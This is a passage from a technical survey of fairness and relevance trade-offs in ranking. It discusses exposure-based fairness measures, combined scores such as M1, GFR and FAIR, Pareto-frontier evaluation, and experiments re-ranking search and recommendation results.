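change in fairness = 2 × attention gap × (exposure gap − attention gap)

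loss of relevance = attention gap × relevance gap

The attention gap is the difference in attention between the two swapped ranks, as a share of total attention. The exposure gap is the difference between the two groups' shares of attention before the swap. Fairness improves most when the attention gap is half the exposure gap. A larger attention gap overcorrects, and if it exceeds the exposure gap, the list becomes less fair than before.

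In the order A, A, B, B, the exposure gap between the groups is 27 percentage points. Swapping ranks two and four, whose shares of attention differ by 8 points, gives A, B, B, A. Swapping ranks one and three, whose shares differ by 20 points, gives B, A, A, B, which is just as fair. But the first swap lowers NDCG from 0.879 to 0.853, and the second to 0.814.

Melucci tested swaps on academic search data from TREC's 2019 and 2020 fair ranking tracks. One test grouped authors by their countries' economic development. The first swap raised the fairness index from 0.563 to 0.659 and lowered expected precision, the chance that the document a user opens is relevant, from 0.585 to 0.576. Three more rounds of swaps changed each score by only 0.003. In some other tests both scores rose, which is possible when the starting order isn't the best for relevance. Melucci suggests that the losses may have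 been small because the lists were short and contained many relevant documents.

### Adding diversity

A diversity requirement adds a third axis, so the frontier becomes a surface. Sometimes a ranking can meet this requirement without losing relevance or fairness. If each group in the graded example had two documents on x and two on y, the system could alternate subtopics in any of the 16 group orders without affecting NDCG or exposure.

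Now suppose instead that all eight documents are about x, and that group B has two more documents, with a gain of only 1, about y. In the order A, B, B, A, the system can replace either or both of the documents from B with these:

| Ranks with a document on y | NDCG | Alpha-NDCG | Divergence from 50–50 (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.853 | 0.713 | 0.010 |
| Three | 0.788 | 0.917 | 0.010 |
| Two | 0.771 | 0.949 | 0.010 |
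| Two and three | 0.706 | 1 | 0.010 |

All four lists are on the three-way frontier for fixed lists, but only the first is on the frontier for relevance and fairness. Requiring an alpha-NDCG of at least 0.9 lowers the highest NDCG available at this level of fairness from 0.853 to 0.788.

### Fairness in the top K results

A fairness rule applied to the whole list can leave the top unbalanced. In a list of 100 results, the first ten get about 22% of the exposure under the usual discount. Group A could fill all ten while group B still gets half the total exposure, from lower positions that few people reach.

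Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Rank with Top-K Fairness*, compare the groups' average exposure from the first K places alone. They train a ranking model to do well on both NDCG and this measure. Training requires a measure that changes smoothly, but a small change in a document's score can suddenly move it into or out of the top K. Their method therefore estimates the score needed to get into the top K and replaces the sharp boundary with a gradual one.

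In tests on film recommendations, their model generally had a higher NDCG than earlier methods at the same level of fairness, for K of 50, 100 and 200. The groups were horror and other films, documentaries and other films, or films from before and after 1990, so the tests don't show how the method would work with demographic groups. Even the smallest K, 50, is far more results than most people look at in a search.

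### What providers want from exposure

Equal exposure may not bring equal benefits. Tu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Equity vs. Equality*, observe that a new brand may want to be seen, while an established one may care mainly about sales. In their model, each provider assigns one value to a user looking at an item and another to a sale:

provider's gain = sum, over its items, of exposure × (value of a look + relevance × value of a sale)

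A ranking is fair if the ratio of actual gain to an agreed expected gain is the same for every provider. Fairness as exposure proportional to relevance is the special case in which a look is worth 1, a sale adds nothing, and the expected gain is the provider's average relevance.

Suppose an established brand and a new brand both have items with a relevance of 0.5 and value a sale at 100. The established brand values a view at 10 and the new brand values it at 100, so a unit of exposure is worth 60 to the established brand and 150 to the new one. For their expected gains to be equal, the established brand must get 71% of the exposure, even though the new brand values exposure more. The platform could correct this by giving the new brand a higher expected gain. Otherwise, a provider could get more exposure by understating how much it values a view.

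Tu and colleagues leave the expected gains to negotiation and suggest that merchants who pay higher promotional fees could expect greater returns. This may be a reasonable contract, but it has a different aim from protecting a disadvantaged group.

Their ranking method, EquityRank, had the lowest unfairness by this measure on three of four datasets. On the musical instruments dataset, the correlation between the mix of views and sales that providers wanted and the mix they got was 0.69, compared with at most 0.12 for the other methods adapted to the same goal. The providers' preferences were random numbers, because the researchers had no data on what real providers want.

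### When relevance labels are biased

Attributing the loss in NDCG to fairness in the graded example assumes that A's documents really are better. Suppose instead that the assessors undervalued group B and all eight documents deserve a gain of 3. Then the true NDCG of A, B, B, A is 1, and the measured loss of 0.147 comes entirely from incorrect labels. The 60–40 target is also too low for B, since a target proportional to true relevance would be 50–50.

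Melucci warns that this may have happened in the TREC data, whose labels came from clicks. Clicks depend on the order in which an earlier system showed the results and on users who may be unfair. A fairer ranking that scores lower on such labels may not be less relevant.

Balagopalan, Jacobs and Biega (2023), in *The Role of Relevance in Fair Ranking*, question whether relevance is a good measure of what a document or person deserves. A searcher's clicks reflect value to the searcher, which may differ from an applicant's merit or from the value of being seen. They set out five conditions for using relevance scores to allocate exposure:

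- Credibility: more deserving items get higher scores.
- Consistency: scores settle down as the amount of data grows.
- Stability: scores vary little when the same system is trained again.
- Comparability: if one item deserves twice as much exposure as another, its score is twice as high.
- Availability: every item has an unbiased score.

They simulated users clicking on ranked results, trained a model on the clicks with a correction for position, and compared its scores with known relevance. On two artificial datasets and one from TREC, the scores met the first three conditions but not the last two. The rank correlation between inferred and true relevance was only 0.09, 0.23 and 0.27. Group averages were much more accurate. On the TREC data, the ratio of the two groups' average relevance was 1.04 using true labels and 1.02 using inferred ones. Click-based scores may therefore be good enough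 for a target that depends on group averages but unsuitable for individual fairness.

The failure on availability is less informative. The test required the inferred scores to have the same distribution as the true labels, but the scores were continuous and the labels had only a few grades.

Using inferred instead of true relevance changed the measured group fairness only slightly, for example from 2.18 to 2.21 on a scale where 1 is fair. When Balagopalan and colleagues made one group much larger than the other, some systems looked fairer than they were. The simulated users clicked in the same way on both groups' items, so these errors arose without user prejudice, and clicks from real users could cause larger ones.

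### When a group is missing from the candidates

If the first pass in the graded example returns only documents from A, re-ranking can't make exposure more equal, because every order has a divergence of 1 bit from equal exposure. Retrieving more candidates can fix this if relevant documents from B exist.

When documents lack group labels, a group can seem to be absent from the results. For one grouping and attention model, Melucci's statistical test classified 38 of 635 queries in the 2019 TREC data as unfair before any swaps. For 25 of the 38, no document had a known group, so all of them counted as "other" and no swap could change the result.

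Some measures give a query a perfect fairness score when one group has no candidates. Singh, Kash and Ohannessian (2026) do this in *Scoring Is Not Enough* because there is nobody to compare. This is reasonable for judging a re-ranker, which can't add candidates, but for a whole search system it would hide the group's complete exclusion.

### The limits of scoring documents separately

Under the Probability Ranking Principle, scoring each document separately and sorting by score is the best method when only relevance matters. Singh and colleagues prove that this method can't achieve every optimal trade-off between relevance and fairness, even if the scoring function knows each document's true relevance and group.

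The proof uses documents that are all equally relevant, so a scoring function can only rank A above B or B above A. The table applies the idea to queries with four candidates. Unfairness is the difference between the groups' average exposure per document, under the usual discount.

| Candidates | A scores higher | B scores higher | Best order |
|---|---|---|---|
| One from A, three from B | A, B, B, B: 0.479 | B, B, B, A: 0.280 | B, A, B, B: 0.013 |
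| Three from A, one from B | A, A, A, B: 0.280 | B, A, A, A: 0.479 | A, B, A, A: 0.013 |

If A always scores higher, the system does badly on the first query, and if B always scores higher, it does badly on the second. For both queries, the best order puts the only document from the smaller group in second place. A scoring function can't do this consistently, because a document's score doesn't depend on which group is smaller for a given query. Adding random noise to each score doesn't solve the problem, since the noise doesn't depend on the other candidates either.

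This result depends partly on when the evaluator averages. Singh and colleagues measure the unfairness of each list shown and then average, while Singh and Joachims first average exposure over all the lists. By the second method, a random shuffle would be perfectly fair to the equally relevant documents in the table. Singh and colleagues also show that scoring can fall short when evaluators add up exposure across different queries. Singh and Joachims's method avoids this limitation because it solves a new linear program for each query, using all the candidates.

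To see how large the gap is, Singh and colleagues generated queries with eight documents of varying relevance and checked all 40,320 orders of each to find the true frontier. The best fixed scoring function fell well short of it, and a trained model with random scores did no better. They then tried two methods that build the list from the top down:

- Greedy search considers the most relevant remaining document from each group and adds whichever gives the better combination of relevance and fairness so far.
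- Beam search does the same but keeps several partial lists, four in their best results, so an early choice that turns out badly doesn't ruin the final list.

Greedy search came close to the frontier when relevance had more weight than fairness, and beam search came closer than greedy search when fairness had more weight. Both did at least as well as the scoring model on records of criminal defendants, where the system had to predict relevance.

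Zhang and colleagues argue nearly the opposite, that training a model for fairness guarantees results on the Pareto frontier and re-ranking afterwards gives worse trade-offs. The proof by Singh and colleagues suggests that this guarantee covers, at best, the rankings that a scoring function can produce, and better rankings may exist outside that set. But Zhang and colleagues' method has the practical advantage of using group labels only during training. Greedy and beam search need a label for every candidate at search time, and a system may not have those labels or be allowed to use them.

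## Single scores that combine relevance and fairness

When one system is more relevant and another is fairer, an evaluator ranking them must decide how much relevance to trade for fairness. Combined scores build that decision into a formula. Three of them apply to a single ranked list with a target for its groups: M1, from TREC's Fair Ranking Track; GFR (group fairness and relevance), from Sakai and colleagues; and FAIR (fairness-aware information retrieval), which Gao, Ge and Shah proposed in *FAIR* (2022).

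Comparing two lists shows how they differ when the target is equal exposure. List 1, from the eight-document example, has four relevant documents from group A. List 6, which is new, has the groups in the order A, B, B, A, but its first document is irrelevant.

| Score | List 1 | List 6 |
|---|---|---|
| NDCG | 1 | 0.610 |
| AWRF | 0.689 | 0.998 |
| M1 | 0.689 | 0.608 |
| GFR, equal weights | 0.664 | 0.617 |
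| GFR, two thirds of the weight on fairness | 0.658 | 0.701 |
| FAIR | 0.591 | 0.599 |

List 1 wins on M1 and on GFR with equal weights. List 6 wins on FAIR and on GFR with more weight on fairness.

### M1, a product

The TREC track multiplies its fairness measure by its relevance measure:

M1 = AWRF × NDCG

The relevance score and the fairness score, AWRF, both assume that attention depends only on rank. When the two are multiplied, a 10% rise in either raises the total by 10%. With two groups and a target of equal attention for each, AWRF can't fall below 0.689, so leaving out a whole group lowers a system's total score by at most 31%.

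Averaging NDCG and AWRF can rank two systems in the opposite order from M1, which multiplies them. Suppose one system leaves out group B and has an NDCG of 0.60 and an AWRF of 0.689, while another gives both groups equal exposure and has an NDCG of 0.40 and an AWRF of 1. The first system has the higher M1 (0.413 versus 0.400), but the second has the higher average (0.700 versus 0.645). M1 depends on percentage differences, and the first system's NDCG is 50% higher while the second's AWRF is 45% higher. The average depends on differences in points, and the second system's lead in AWRF (0.311) is larger than the first's lead in NDCG (0.20).

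### GFR, a weighted sum

Sakai and colleagues add the parts instead, with weights that sum to 1:

GFR = w₀ × relevance + sum, over the attributes, of wₘ × GF for that attribute

Attributes such as gender or region define the groups, and GF measures how close the groups' shares are to the target at the point where a reader stops. For relevance, GFR uses ERR or another measure that is based on the same model of the reader but behaves more like NDCG. GFR therefore has a single user model, in which the reader's stopping point determines both how much benefit she has had and what mix of groups she has seen.

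As a side effect, relevance also influences GF, the fairness part of the score. List 6 has a GF of 0.870. If its first document were relevant, GF would fall to 0.779, because half of the readers would stop there and see only group A. GFR would still rise, from 0.617 to 0.731, because ERR would rise by more than GF fell.

Sakai and colleagues give every part of the score the same weight in their experiments and leave the choice of weights to future work. In the example, list 6 scores higher than list 1 only when fairness has more than about 59% of the weight. With equal weights, relevance counts for less as the evaluator adds attributes. It has half the weight when gender is the only attribute, and a third when region is added.

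### FAIR, a discount for imbalance

Gao and colleagues reduce the gain of each document according to how unbalanced the list is at that rank:

FAIR = (sum, over the ranks, of rank weight × gain / (1 + KL divergence of the results so far from the target)) / ideal DCG

The evaluator can take the gain and rank weights from NDCG, alpha-NDCG or RBP, and so adopts that measure's user model. The table uses NDCG with a gain of 1 for each relevant document. An irrelevant document adds nothing to FAIR, however well it balances the groups, but it affects the balance for the documents below it.

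The formula can give a higher score to an order that is worse for the user. A single result can't be balanced, so with two groups and an equal target, the first result has a divergence of 0.69 (in natural logarithms, which Gao and colleagues use) and loses 41% of its gain. If a list has one relevant document from A and one irrelevant document from B, the sum is 0.591 with the relevant document first. With the relevant document second, the groups are balanced when the reader reaches it, and the sum is 0.631. For the same reason, list 6 scores higher than list 1, even though list 6 starts with an irrelevant result.

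Gao and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness, that the ideal DCG makes no allowance for targets a list can't meet. Even with four relevant documents, the order A, B, B, A scores only 0.83.

In a test on 100 Google queries, each with two subtopics as its groups, FAIR and RBP gave higher scores to different rankings. Google's own top ten scored slightly higher on RBP than a version re-ranked for fairness (0.975 to 0.969), but lower on FAIR (0.67 to 0.77).

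### Interpolation

Das and Lease rescale each score so that the worst system in the comparison gets 0 and the best gets 1, and then take a mean:

arithmetic mean = (relevance + fairness) / 2

geometric mean = √(relevance × fairness)

Their fairness score ignores rank, so there is no user model behind it. They tried both means on 129 runs from a TREC news search task, treating the four news sources as groups. The choice of mean changed the order of these two runs:

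| Run | Relevance | Fairness | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SN1 | 1.000 | 0.116 | 0.558 | 0.340 |
| SN4 | 0.847 | 0.177 | 0.512 | 0.387 |

The geometric mean penalizes imbalance between its parts more heavily, so SN4 gains more from its small advantage in fairness. The fairest run had the lowest relevance, which became 0 after rescaling, so its geometric mean was also 0.

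Das and Lease note that rescaling makes the scores depend on which systems are in the comparison. It can even reverse two systems whose own results haven't changed. Suppose three systems have these raw scores:

| System | Relevance | Fairness |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Q | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| S | 0.20 | 0.50 |

After rescaling, the arithmetic mean is 0.875 for Q and 0.75 for P. Adding a system with a relevance of 0.30 and a fairness of 0 stretches the fairness scale, so the fairness gap between P and Q shrinks from half of the scale to less than a quarter. P then has the higher mean, 0.889 to 0.875.

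### Weights and spread

Rescaling at least deals with a real problem, which is that two scores can have equal weights and very unequal influence. Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Analysis of Pareto-based Joint Evaluation of Fairness and Relevance*, give an example with three models:

| Model | Relevance | Fairness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.94 | 0.1 | 0.52 |
| B | 0.93 | 0.2 | 0.565 |
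| C | 0.92 | 0.3 | 0.61 |

The average of relevance and fairness ranks the models in the same order as fairness alone, because fairness varies ten times as much as relevance. When the two scores are multiplied, the one with larger percentage differences has more influence on the ranking. M1, for example, multiplies NDCG by AWRF. If every system in a benchmark has an AWRF between 0.95 and 0.99, fairness can reverse the order of two systems under M1 only when their NDCG scores are within about 4% of each other.

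Weighting the two measures equally is also a value judgment. In a plain average of NDCG and AWRF, a gain of 0.1 in either makes up for a loss of 0.1 in the other. For two groups with an equal target, raising AWRF from 0.9 to 1 means moving from roughly an 84–16 split of exposure to an even one. Someone who thinks that change is worth more than 0.1 of NDCG should not use the plain average, and the data cannot show whether they are right.

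### Joint measures for individual items

Researchers on recommender systems have more combined measures, most of which compare each item's exposure with its relevance to users. Rampisela, Ruotsalo and colleagues (2024) tested nine of these measures in *Can We Trust Recommender System Fairness Evaluation?*, using data about music, beauty products, videos and films. They used four recommenders, each with and without re-ranking for fairness.

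Three of the nine measures ranked the systems much as relevance measures did, four were closer to fairness measures, and the other two followed no consistent pattern. Measures from different groups often contradicted each other, and none reliably accounted for both relevance and fairness.

The researchers also built an artificial dataset of 1,000 users and 10,000 items. Every user first got the same ten items, which were relevant to only one user. The researchers then replaced these items step by step with relevant ones that had received less exposure, until every user had ten relevant items that nobody else got. Separate relevance and fairness measures covered the full range from 0 to 1, but five of the joint measures stayed between 0 and 0.0015. The best score on those five is 0, so even the starting lists looked almost perfectly fair.

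Much of this comes from how the scores are calculated. One of the five scores is the average squared gap between actual and ideal exposure across all user-item pairs. Most items are irrelevant to a given user and the system doesn't show them, so nearly all of the gaps are 0 and the average is tiny. A difference of 0.001 between two systems that looks negligible may therefore be large. Rampisela and colleagues recommend measuring item fairness separately from relevance.

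### Distance from the Pareto frontier

A year later, Rampisela, Ruotsalo and colleagues (2025), in *Joint Evaluation of Fairness and Relevance in Recommender Systems with Pareto Frontier*, proposed a combined score that compares a system with what is achievable on the same data. It works in three steps:

1. Build a frontier from the test data. An algorithm starts by giving users as many items as possible that they are known to like. It then repeatedly replaces the most recommended item with one that has had less exposure, and records relevance and fairness after each replacement.
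2. Choose a reference point on the resulting curve. The halfway point along its length gives the two aims equal weight, and points nearer either end favour relevance or fairness.
3. Measure the straight-line distance from the system's two scores to the reference point. A shorter distance is better.

In the paper's illustration, model A is the fairest, B is the most relevant, and C is reasonably good at both. A has the highest average (0.55, against 0.50 for C and 0.43 for B), but C is much closer to the reference point than the other two (a distance of 0.38, against 0.58 for both A and B).

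The thesis *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* includes both papers, and the 2026 study by Rampisela and colleagues tests the distance score further. The algorithm can be checked against an exhaustive search only on samples of a few users, where it found the exact frontier at least 93% of the time. Computing the full frontier took up to 14 hours on the slowest dataset, but 6 to 12 points on the curve were enough to rank systems in nearly the same order as the full frontier.

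The study compared 16 versions of recommenders on six datasets. The average and the distance ranked different systems first in 29% of cases, rising to 44% when the relevance measure took rank into account, as NDCG does. For artificial systems that ranged from no relevance to the maximum, they disagreed in 74% of cases. These disagreements don't show which score is right, and the researchers sometimes treat a mismatch with their own measure as a fault in the other one. A more independent test compared both scores with simple counts of the relevant items and the distinct items that each system recommended. On four of the six datasets, the average more often had the stronger correlation with these counts, which the researchers take as a sign that it favours one aim more heavily than the distance does.

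The name is slightly misleading, since the score measures distance from a single point rather than from the whole frontier. Suppose the reference point is 0.8 on both scores. A system with relevance 0.80 and fairness 0.70 is 0.10 away. If its relevance rises to 0.95 and its fairness stays the same, the distance grows to 0.18, so the score gets worse even though the system has improved. The researchers assume that no system surpasses the reference point on either score. That is plausible for recommenders that find few of the relevant items, but less so for a good search engine.

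All of this work concerns individual items in recommendation, where fairness means distributing recommendations evenly over a catalogue, across all users, with no groups and no target distribution. The findings about the nine measures therefore don't show how M1 or GFR behaves. The effect of unequal spread also applies to groups in search, because it is a property of averages. The idea of comparing a system with what is achievable applies too, but the frontier would have to be constructed differently, for example by solving Singh and Joachims's linear program for each query, and the evaluator would first have to choose a target. Rampisela and colleagues leave group fairness to future work.

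### Where diversity fits

M1, Das and Lease's means and the distance score do not measure diversity. Lists 2 and 3 of the eight-document example both have an M1 of 0.998, although list 2 omits half of the subject. GFR does not measure diversity either, unless the evaluator treats subtopics as one of the attributes and sets a target for them. FAIR includes diversity when the gain comes from alpha-NDCG. The groups in Gao and colleagues' tests were subtopics or film companies, so a demographic version would need a separate set of labels.

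According to Rampisela and colleagues, Pathiyan Cherumanal, Scholer and Spina (2025) combine relevance, diversity and fairness by taking the harmonic mean of NDCG, alpha-NDCG and AWRF. The mean is 0.87 for list 1, which leaves out a group, 0.88 for list 2, which leaves out a subtopic, and 0.999 for list 3. The best list scores highest, but the two flawed lists score almost the same.

### One number or several

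The main argument for reporting relevance and fairness scores separately is that a combined score doesn't show which of the two is low. An M1 of 0.689 could belong to list 1, with perfect relevance and a missing group, or to an exactly balanced list with an NDCG of 0.689. Developers would need to find documents from group B for the first list but improve the relevance of the second. Gao and colleagues concede that two systems with opposite strengths can tie on FAIR, and call this an inherent drawback of a single integrated measure.

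A plot of relevance against fairness keeps this information. It also shows when one system beats another on both, so no weights are needed to compare them. The evaluator needs a value judgment only to choose among the systems that no other system beats on both.

Usually no single system is best on both relevance and fairness. On all six datasets in the 2026 study, the most relevant system was not the fairest. But a benchmark that ranks systems needs a single order, and a company can usually make only one system its default. Gao and colleagues add that developers need a single objective if they want to optimize a system for both aims.

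Evaluators can also produce a single ranking of systems by setting a minimum for one score and ordering the systems that meet it by the other score. Rampisela and colleagues suggest something similar for choosing a reference point, such as the fairest result achievable with an NDCG of at least 0.8. In the example, a minimum NDCG of 0.8 would select list 1, and a minimum AWRF of 0.9 would select list 6. Choosing a minimum is as much a value judgment as choosing a weight, but a product team can state the minimum in terms that other people can dispute, such as that neither group should get less than 40% of the exposure.

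## Experiments with constructed and re-ranked lists

Researchers can test whether diversity and fairness measures agree by scoring lists whose composition they control. Pathiyan Cherumanal and colleagues scored every order of two kinds of argument, while Gao and Shah re-ranked real search results to balance their topics. In both studies, more diverse lists were generally fairer when the fairness target was equal shares, but not when it was proportional shares.

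### All 32 orders of five arguments

Pathiyan Cherumanal and colleagues built lists of five arguments, each either for a claim (PRO) or against it (CON), which gives 32 possible sequences of PRO and CON. Every argument was equally relevant, so all the lists had the same NDCG. The researchers treated the two stances as subtopics in alpha-NDCG and as groups in rKL, which they calculated with a cutoff at each of the five ranks. The target for rKL was each stance's share of all relevant arguments in the collection, which they set first at one to one and then at four PRO arguments for every CON argument.

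| Target for PRO and CON | Tau between rKL and alpha-NDCG, alpha = 0.5 | The same, alpha = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | −0.84 | −1.00 |
| 4 to 1 | −0.17 | −0.20 |

A low rKL means a fair list and a high alpha-NDCG means a diverse one, so a tau of −1 is perfect agreement.

With the one-to-one target, the 32 orders have only ten distinct scores on each measure. Swapping PRO and CON changes neither score, whether the swap covers the whole list or only the part after a balanced start. Leaving out ties, the measures disagree on 36 of the 444 pairs of orders. In each of these, one list has a four-to-one split but introduces the second stance early, as in P, C, P, P, P, while the other has a three-to-two split but introduces it later, as in P, P, C, C, P. rKL favours the first list and alpha-NDCG favours the second. When alpha rises to 0.9, a second or third argument on the same side adds almost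 nothing to alpha-NDCG, so the rank at which the second stance first appears matters more and the disagreements vanish.

The next table shows seven of the orders. Prefix divergence is a weighted average in bits, as in NDKL. rKL scales the same total differently but ranks the lists in the same order.

| Order | Alpha-NDCG | Prefix divergence, 1-to-1 target | Prefix divergence, 4-to-1 target |
|---|---|---|---|
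| P, C, P, C, P | 1 | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| C, P, C, P, C | 1 | 0.36 | 1.10 |
| P, P, C, C, P | 0.970 | 0.57 | 0.26 |
| P, C, P, P, P | 0.929 | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| C, P, P, P, P | 0.929 | 0.42 | 0.87 |
| P, P, P, P, P | 0.692 | 1 | 0.32 |
| C, C, C, C, C | 0.692 | 1 | 2.32 |

Alpha-NDCG does not use a target, so its scores stay the same when the target changes. Under the four-to-one target, prefix divergence differs between lists with the same alpha-NDCG score, such as the first two in the table.

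The result at rank one explains much of the fall in tau. With a target of exactly 80–20, every order that starts with CON has a worse prefix divergence than every order that starts with PRO. Each of the 16 orders that start with PRO has a mirror image that starts with CON and has the same alpha-NDCG. The 256 comparisons between the two halves therefore cancel out in tau.

In the half of the lists that start with CON, the more diverse lists tend to be fairer (tau between diversity and fairness is 0.63). These lists already have too much CON, so adding PRO arguments makes them both more diverse and fairer. In the half that start with PRO, the more diverse lists tend to be slightly less fair (tau is −0.20). These lists need only one CON argument in five to match the target, and any more make them less fair.

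Applying the formulas to all 32 orders reproduces the published −0.84 and −1.00. With a target of exactly 80–20, the formulas give about −0.11 instead of the published −0.17, so the original calculation probably differed in some detail. Both values are weak.

The study's results for rND, which uses the plain difference in shares, are harder to accept. With two groups, this difference is the same whichever group is protected. Yet the published tau between rND and alpha-NDCG is −0.48 with CON as the protected group and 0.00 with PRO. Under the one-to-one target, rND should rank the 32 lists exactly as rKL does, so its tau should also be −0.84, but the published value is −0.14.

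### One-sided lists

Under the four-to-one target, Pathiyan Cherumanal and colleagues found that rKL was 0.15 for the list with only PRO arguments and 1.00 for the list with only CON arguments. They had expected both to score as very unfair, since each leaves out one side. The scores differ because, as with groups A and B earlier, the KL divergence from an 80–20 target is 0.32 bits if the larger side fills the list and 2.32 bits if the smaller side does.

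KL divergence reflects how surprising a list would be if it were drawn at random from the target distribution. When 80% of arguments are PRO, a random list of five would be all PRO 33% of the time and all CON 0.03% of the time. An all-PRO list is therefore weak evidence that a system favours one side, and KL divergence is a sensible measure for detecting such bias. It is less suited to measuring harm to the minority, who get no exposure in an all-PRO list even if chance could easily have produced it.

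The order C, P, P, P, P shows a worse problem. It has exactly the four-to-one mix that the target requires, but its prefix divergence is 0.87, against 0.32 for the list with no CON arguments. The prefix at rank one contains only a CON argument, which is very far from an 80–20 mix, and the low values at later ranks don't offset this. Exposure divergence, which first adds up attention over the whole list, orders the two lists more sensibly, with 0.08 bits for the mixed list and 0.32 bits for the all-PRO list.

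Draws, Tintarev and Gadiraju (2020), in *Assessing Viewpoint Diversity in Search Results Using Ranking Fairness Metrics*, found a similar imbalance in longer lists. They simulated rankings of 700 documents about whether zoos should exist, with documents opposing zoos as the minority. They generated 1,000 lists at each of 21 levels of bias, from strongly favouring the minority to strongly favouring everyone else. Their version of rKL, which is calculated at every rank, averaged about 0.03 with no bias and reached 1 when the minority came first. When the minority came last, the score was lower, and it fell further as the minority shrank, from 0.78 with 300 documents opposing zoos to 0.40 with 180.

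Draws and colleagues regard this as reasonable, since a run of majority documents is less odd when the majority is larger. They also found that the measure barely distinguished low levels of bias and recommend the plain difference in shares in those cases.

Schumacher and colleagues tested lists of 100 in which one group filled all the top places and the other filled all the bottom ones. As they varied the groups' sizes, none of the measures they plotted gave the same penalty regardless of which group was on top. *A fairness-aware extension of Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis for ranking* (2026), which still uses rKL, describes the measure's worst case as a protected group entirely at the bottom or entirely at the top, although the two can score very differently when the groups differ in size.

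### Re-ranking Google and New York Times results

Gao and Shah collected the first 100 Google results for each of 100 popular queries in 2019. After they removed pages they could not download, about 74 documents per query remained. Annotators marked each one as relevant or not, and about 80% were relevant. For a second test, they used 50 queries on a collection of New York Times articles from TREC, where fewer than 30% of the judged documents were relevant. These articles had no existing order, so the researchers first ranked them with BM25, a standard word-matching formula.

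Neither collection had group labels. Gao and Shah used k-means clustering, which puts documents with similar wording together, to divide the results for each query into two clusters. For "hurricane lane update", one cluster was mostly about the storm's severity and forecast, and the other mostly about announcements from the government and travel agencies.

Their fair epsilon-greedy algorithm selects ten documents so that each cluster gets a quota of places. It starts with the top result and then repeats two steps:

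1. With probability epsilon, choose a cluster at random. Otherwise, choose the first cluster if it has fewer documents than its quota requires so far, and the second cluster if not.
2. Add the highest-ranked remaining document from the chosen cluster.

When the list is full, the algorithm sorts the selected documents back into their original order.

Suppose a search engine's first eight documents come from clusters A, A, A, A, B, A, B, B, and the algorithm must choose two from each cluster with epsilon at 0. It first takes the document at rank one, which is from A. A's quota after one document is half a document, so A is ahead and the next document comes from B, at rank five. After two documents A has exactly its quota of one, so the algorithm takes another document from B, at rank seven. A is now behind, so the last document comes from A, at rank two. Sorting the four documents gives the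 order A, A, B, B.

The counts are equal, but A gets 64% of the exposure because the final sort puts both of its documents first. Gao and Shah's measure of bias doesn't account for order. When the target is equal shares, it is the KL divergence of the two clusters' document counts from 50–50, so A, A, B, B scores a perfect 0. Gao and Shah themselves describe a set of ten CEO pictures that is diverse but unfair because the five men come before the five women. With the usual discount, those men would get 65% of the exposure.

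For the proportional target, they measured bias as the KL divergence between the clusters' shares in the top ten and in all the results for the query, with the target first and smoothing to avoid zeros. The table compares some of their methods:

| Method | Bias, Google | Alpha-NDCG@10, Google | Bias, New York Times | Alpha-NDCG@10, New York Times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ranking | 0.299 | 0.847 | 0.310 | 0.507 |
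| Random documents, no quotas | 0.252 | 0.838 | 0.253 | 0.525 |
| Equal shares, epsilon = 0 | 0.0003 | 0.948 | 0 | 0.581 |
| Equal shares, random documents from each cluster | 0.0005 | 0.919 | 0 | 0.578 |
| Proportional shares, epsilon = 0 | 0.002 | 0.896 | 0.003 | 0.559 |
| Proportional shares, epsilon = 1 | 0.153 | 0.931 | 0.153 | 0.573 |

Equal quotas nearly eliminated the bias in both collections and raised alpha-NDCG. Under equal quotas, randomness contributed little, since scores on the Google data did not differ significantly at epsilon values of 0, 0.01 and 0.1. Under proportional quotas, more randomness made the lists more diverse. When epsilon is 1, the algorithm ignores the quotas and chooses each cluster half the time, so the list moves towards an equal split and away from the proportional target.

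### When the groups are also the subtopics

Gao and Shah don't state where the subtopic labels for alpha-NDCG came from. Annotators judged only whether a document was relevant to the query as a whole. Their list of notation calls the clusters diversity or "subtopic" groups and includes no other subtopics.

The results also suggest that the clusters served as the subtopics. On the Google data, choosing documents at random gave an alpha-NDCG of 0.838, while randomly choosing equal numbers from each cluster gave 0.919. The methods differ mainly in their use of the clusters, and equal numbers would raise the score this much only if the clusters closely matched the subtopics.

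If the clusters were also the subtopics, the correlation between balance and diversity is partly built in. The algorithm evens out the number of documents from each cluster, the bias measure depends on how even those numbers are, and alpha-NDCG gives less credit for each additional document from the same cluster. Such a study can measure how closely the formulas agree, but not whether covering more topics helps a demographic group.

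Pathiyan Cherumanal and colleagues also used the same labels for groups and subtopics, but they did so openly, because they wanted to see how the measures respond to stance. Their tau of −0.84 therefore comes from a favourable case, in which groups and subtopics are identical and every document is relevant.

Clusters of similar wording, like groupings by the benefits and harms of coffee, are a poor stand-in for demographic groups unless the wording happens to follow the authors' gender or region. *Toward a fairer information retrieval system* (Gao, 2021) describes them as a general-purpose clustering of text. When Gao and Shah used a standard measure of cluster separation to set the number of clusters for 30 of the Google queries, the average was about 37 per query, so dividing the results into two was a practical choice.

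### Whether relevance improved

Gao and Shah conclude that fairness improved relevance as well as diversity. But they measured relevance only with alpha-NDCG, ERR-IA and NRBP, a version of rank-biased precision that also reduces credit for repetition. All three measures combine relevance with subtopic coverage. They do not report plain NDCG or the number of relevant documents in each list.

Diversity measures such as alpha-NDCG can rise while relevance falls. List 2 of the eight-document example, with four relevant documents on x, has an NDCG of 1 and an alpha-NDCG of 0.713. A list with one relevant document on x, one on y and then two irrelevant documents has a lower NDCG, 0.637, but a higher alpha-NDCG, 0.778.

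The rise from 0.847 to 0.948 could therefore have come with better, unchanged or worse relevance. When Gao and colleagues later tested FAIR, re-ranking for fairness slightly lowered ordinary rank-biased precision, which suggests a small loss of relevance.

### How many points each correlation has

Gao and Shah report a Pearson correlation of about −0.95 between bias and alpha-NDCG under equal shares, in both collections. Pearson correlation measures how close points lie to a straight line. Under proportional shares, the correlation was 0.60 for Google and 0.70 for the New York Times, and neither was statistically significant. They conclude that fairness correlates with diversity when the target is equal shares but not when it is proportional.

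Each point in these correlations is one method's average over all queries, so the number of points doesn't depend on the number of queries. For Google, the Kendall values under equal shares are consistent with 12 points, apparently seven methods with equal quotas and five without quotas. The values under proportional shares are consistent with seven points, all for methods with quotas.

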